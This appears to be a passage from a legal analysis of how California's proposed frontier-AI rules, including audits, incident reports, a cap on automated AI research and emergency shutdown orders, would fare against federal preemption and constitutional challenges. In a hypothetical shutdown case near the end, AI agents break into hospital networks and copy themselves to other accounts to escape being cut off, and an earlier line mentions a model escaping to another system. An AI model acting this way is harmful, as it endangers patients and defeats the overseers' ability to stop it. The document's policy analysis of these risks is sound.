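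California might send its own inspectors. The audit clause applies to assessments "by a person other than its developer", and courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include a government. A developer would reply that Congress would not have banned private auditors but let state employees do the same job. California could also use subpoenas under its general laws, but Rob Bonta's dispute with OpenAI shows how slow that process can be.

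A California standard could also conflict with the federal test for acceptable risk, which requires only that a model's benefits outweigh its dangers. Suppose California forbids the release of any model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and a federally licensed auditor finds that one such model's medical value outweighs the danger. The developer can obey both laws by not releasing the model, so it would have to argue, as Honda did about airbags, that Congress wanted to leave the choice to companies. California has the better argument, because the bill describes the federal rules for safety frameworks as "minimum requirements", which normally leave room for stricter state rules.

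The RSI proposal would probably survive only in part. Section 9(b) does not mention limits on how a company develops AI, so the cap on computing power for automated research would probably survive. The duty to disclose how much computing power goes into that research probably would not, because the section lists information about a model's training that relates to catastrophic risk. California could then limit the figure to 20% but could not require companies to disclose it. The attorney general might learn something from the federal reports on internal use that states can sign up to receive, but the bill does not require those reports to include the figure.

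### Whether Section 9(b) reaches a shutdown order

The wording of Section 9(b) does not cover a shutdown order, which is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. It does seem to cover one part of California's plan, because requiring an outside body to check that a company's shutdown procedure works would count as requiring verification of a practice for managing catastrophic risk. California could still order a company to use its shutdown switch, but without that check, it might not find out that the switch was broken until an emergency.

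The other danger for California is that a court might treat Section 8, the secretary of commerce's emergency power, as the only way to stop a model. But the bill makes that power exclusive only among federal officials, so a judge could reasonably conclude that Congress knew how to exclude other decision-makers and chose not to exclude the states.

A developer would point to its protections under Section 8, which requires the secretary to justify a provisional order if the developer asks for a hearing, and to lift any order once the risk has passed. The developer could argue that Congress had balanced safety against the harm of losing a model, and that a state order with weaker protections would upset that balance.

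The strength of this argument would depend on what the secretary had done. If the secretary had never examined the model, California's order would not contradict any federal decision. But suppose the secretary suspended a model on 1 June, then found it safe and lifted the suspension on 20 June. If California ordered a shutdown on 22 June based on the same evidence, the developer would have a strong claim that the state was obstructing federal law. New evidence of danger on 21 June would weaken that claim.

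Congress could settle the matter with a sentence that either extends Section 8's exclusivity to the states or preserves their emergency powers.

### Who decides what is "more protective"

The federal floor in Trahan's November summary would preserve state laws that are "more protective" than the federal law. Who would decide which laws qualify is an open question, according to Broadband Breakfast.

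Unless Congress chose someone else, judges would decide whether a state law survives. That could mean years of litigation over each law, but it would keep the decision away from officials who oppose state regulation. Congress could instead give the job to an agency. The federal law on electronic money transfers, which also sets a minimum that states can exceed, lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determine whether a state law gives consumers greater protection.

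An agency would be quicker, but California has reason to be wary of needing federal approval. Under the Clean Air Act, which Trahan's office cited as a model for shared enforcement in the June draft, the state needs a federal waiver to set its own emission standards for new vehicles. In 2025 Congress passed resolutions cancelling three of those waivers, and Trump signed them. If the Commerce Department had to approve each state AI law as more protective than the federal minimum, a hostile secretary could keep states from exceeding that minimum by refusing approval.

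Even deadlines can be difficult to compare, because a shorter deadline can be less protective if it starts later. The FRONTIER Act gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it reasonably believes one has occurred, while California's advisers want 48 hours. If engineers saw convincing evidence at 9 a.m. on Monday and confirmed the incident at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the federal report would be due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If California counted from confirmation, its report would not be due until 9 a.m. on Friday.

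Congress would also have to say whether courts should compare individual rules or whole laws. California's law might require faster reports than the federal law but impose smaller fines. If judges compared the laws as a whole, one weak provision could put the rest at risk of preemption, so a rule-by-rule comparison would be safer for the state.

Some proposals protect certain people at the expense of others. If a criminal is using a model to break into a bank while a hospital uses it to detect intruders, shutting the model down protects the bank but exposes the hospital. A developer could similarly object to the RSI cap by arguing that slower American research leaves the country less able to defend itself. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by preserving any state law that does not make it impossible to obey the federal one. A judge can apply that test without ranking the two laws.

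### The dormant Commerce Clause after National Pork Producers v. Ross

Without a federal statute, a developer challenging a California AI law would probably start with the constitutional limits on burdening interstate commerce. The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in small pens, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost of bigger pens. The producers did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers.

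The challengers first argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. This matters for AI because nearly any safety law for a frontier model affects a product that people use nationwide.

The producers' second argument was that the ban failed the Pike test, which xAI also invoked against Colorado, because its burden on commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits. They lost five to four, but the majority disagreed on why. Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections. Gorsuch and Thomas also agreed with Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Barrett and the four dissenters thought they had, and the dissenters would have let the lawsuit continue.

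Five justices therefore accepted that one state's rules for a product can place a substantial burden on national commerce. A developer with good evidence of cost could ask a court to weigh that burden, but it would need to answer Barrett's objection that judges cannot compare economic costs with moral benefits. She might find it just as hard to compare lost revenue with a small chance of mass deaths.

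Baseline standards, audits and incident reports should survive this test if they treat companies inside and outside California alike. They would raise costs, but so did California's rule requiring larger pig pens, which survived. An RSI cap is riskier for the state because a developer would have to repeat much of its most expensive work to train a separate model for California, whereas a pork producer could keep some pigs in larger pens for the California market and raise the rest as before.

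The cap would be easiest to defend if it covered only research done in California, because states have long regulated dangerous work within their borders, such as blasting and chemical manufacturing. Applying it to a Nevada laboratory with no Californian staff or customers would be hardest to defend, because the Court in *Ross* distinguished the pork ban from laws that directly regulate dealings between outsiders with no connection to the state.

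*AI Worker Protection*, a proposed ballot initiative on the California Attorney General's website, shows how legislators could limit a law's reach outside the state. It would apply to companies that do substantial frontier AI research in California, meaning that their main research site is there or that at least 100 people in the state work mainly on frontier AI. It also excludes activity wholly outside California that has no material connection to the state's users, facilities or staff. A clause like that would remove the easiest target for a legal challenge, though the law could still burden other states.

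### Free speech and forced disclosure

The First Amendment is the main threat to the parts of California's plan that require companies to put information in writing. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has applied a relaxed test when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. In 2018 it refused to apply that test to a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. Xavier Becerra, now governor-elect, defended the law unsuccessfully as attorney general.

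Two 2024 Ninth Circuit decisions are closer to AI. In one, the court blocked a California rule that required online businesses to write reports assessing how their products might expose children to harmful material, and to give those reports to the state on request. It held that the state was forcing companies to express opinions about potential harm. In the other, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Federal trial judges in California must follow both decisions.

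A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is also an opinion about potential harm. California would answer that the 2024 cases concerned lawful but unpleasant speech, whereas testing whether a model can help make nerve gas measures what a product can do. This distinction is reasonable, and the state could strengthen it by asking for test results rather than general views about danger. A percentage of computing power is a plain fact, as are the date of a model's escape and the name of the system it reached. Incident reports are therefore the safest of the disclosure proposals.

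Independent testing depends less on the company's own words, because an auditor who runs a model at the company's laboratory is conducting an inspection and writes the report. The company could still object if the state made it publish the auditor's opinion as its own.

### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

A shutdown or a cap raises a different free-speech question, because it stops software instead of forcing a company to speak. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech. But in 2001 the federal appeals court that covers New York upheld an order barring a website from posting a program for copying DVDs. It reasoned that the law targeted what the program did when it ran, not any idea the code expressed.

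Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment should protect a model's output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally should, largely because users have a right to receive information and to use AI in composing their own speech. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's output is not a message from its developer or anyone else, so safety laws should not have to pass the strictest First Amendment tests. The courts have not settled the question. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

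California could probably defend a shutdown even if Volokh and his colleagues are right. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The closure stopped book sales, but New York was acting against conduct unrelated to books. If AI agents are breaking into computers, California can likewise argue that it is stopping the break-ins. The argument would fail if officials ordered a shutdown because they disliked a model's answers about politics.

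The Court's 2025 decision on TikTok also helps, because it upheld a law that could shut down an app with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. But the justices gave weight to Congress's judgement about national security, and a California official would get much less deference on that subject.

The cap is less like a restriction on speech than a shutdown is, because it limits how a laboratory uses its computers but leaves its researchers free to publish. A rule against publishing research on RSI would be far more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

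### Due process in an emergency

The Constitution generally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before a state takes away something valuable, but courts make an exception for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy 47 barrels of rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld a federal statute that let inspectors close a surface mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days.

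California could follow the mining law closely. An official would make written findings, the order would take effect immediately, and the company would get a hearing within days. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a provisional order could last 40 days before anyone ruled on it. A state that copied that timetable would risk a due process claim, because a month offline could cost a large developer billions of dollars.

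The federal government recently set an example to avoid. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether, and the company had "no due process". He left open whether the restriction was wise, but considered the improvised procedure a serious problem either way.

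A statute that allowed a shutdown whenever a model seemed "unsafe" would also cause trouble, because a company could not know how to avoid a shutdown under such a vague standard. Requiring officials to find specific facts, such as an active intrusion that the developer had failed to stop, would protect the company and make a shutdown order easier to defend.

### National security and foreign affairs

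In a few cases a president has displaced state law without a statute. California once required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors could find unpaid claims. The Supreme Court struck the law down 5–4 in 2003 because it interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries to settle such claims. Five years later the Court limited that power, holding that a memorandum from President Bush was not enough to make Texas reopen criminal cases, even to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice.

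Trump could not preempt California's proposals with just an order or a speech about competition with China. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September would not conflict with any of the proposals. But if Trump made an agreement with China that let both countries automate AI research up to a certain level, a developer could argue that a stricter California cap undermined it.

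The federal government has a better argument when it is itself using the model. States may not directly regulate federal operations, and a shutdown could take a tool away from soldiers or intelligence officers while they are using it. California could reduce this risk by exempting copies that run on federal systems. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

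The president might also use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind Biden's reporting rules. It lets the president require companies to give priority to contracts that serve national defence. In April 2020 Trump invoked it to try to keep meat-processing plants open while local officials were closing some because of COVID-19. If the president ordered a developer to keep supplying its model under a defence contract, that order would rest on a statute and could override California's order. He would find it much harder to use one contract to justify keeping the model online for millions of ordinary users.

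### A nationwide shutdown in court

Suppose California enacts a shutdown power that takes effect in January 2028, and Congress has still passed nothing. On Monday 6 March, agents running on a San Francisco company's newest model break into the networks of two hospitals in Fresno and three in other states. The company cuts off the customer whose account started the attack, but the agents have copied themselves to other accounts. At 2 p.m. a state official orders the company to switch the model off for 72 hours. The model has 60 million American users, 7 million of them in California. That evening the company asks a federal judge to block the order.

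The company's best argument concerns the other 53 million users, who did not elect the official and some of whom run businesses that will stop working. The company would cite the five justices who saw a substantial burden in the pork case, and add that a farmer could at least keep selling pork in Ohio. It would also argue that the official should have tried slower or narrower measures, such as blocking the model from using the internet, and that the company never got a chance to explain why those would work.

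It could find some support in Bullock's July essay, where he wrote that the federal government is, "constitutionally and practically speaking", the only body that can realistically be entrusted with extremely complex national security projects. He was arguing for stronger federal institutions, not against state shutdowns, and he accepted in the same essay that states will need to address local harms from AI. But a company's lawyers would quote him on the dangers of letting a state make a decision with national consequences.

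California would reply that it is regulating a company within its borders, whose staff can switch the model off from San Francisco. If a chemical plant in Richmond supplied the whole country and began to leak, the state could close it, even if factories in Ohio ran short. The order does not favour Californian businesses, and Jed Stiglitz of Cornell has said that the core of the Commerce Clause argument requires such favouritism. Two of the victims are Californian hospitals, and an order limited to Californian users would not protect them from agents running elsewhere.

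The state would also have a good procedural defense, because it acted during an attack, the company had already tried a narrower measure that failed, and the order expires on Thursday afternoon. A judge asked to block the order that night would have to weigh three days of lost service against the chance that a patient dies because a hospital cannot read its records, and would probably let the order stand.

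The result could change by the end of the week. If the agents are gone by Wednesday and the official extends the order for 90 days because the model might do it again, the state would be relying on a prediction. The burden on users elsewhere would be 30 times as large, and there would be time for a full hearing. The company could offer to restore the model without its ability to act on other computers. If California refused, the burden would start to look clearly excessive, and the company would have a good chance of winning.

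The company's location also matters. If its headquarters and staff were in Seattle, California could no longer compare it to a leaking plant in Richmond and would have to rely on the company's sales to Californians and the harm in Fresno. Those grounds might support an order to stop serving California, but a court would be more reluctant to let the state shut down a Washington company's model for everyone.

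An appeals court would have little time to review an order that lasts only three days, so the rule for extending an order would protect a developer more than the rule for issuing one.
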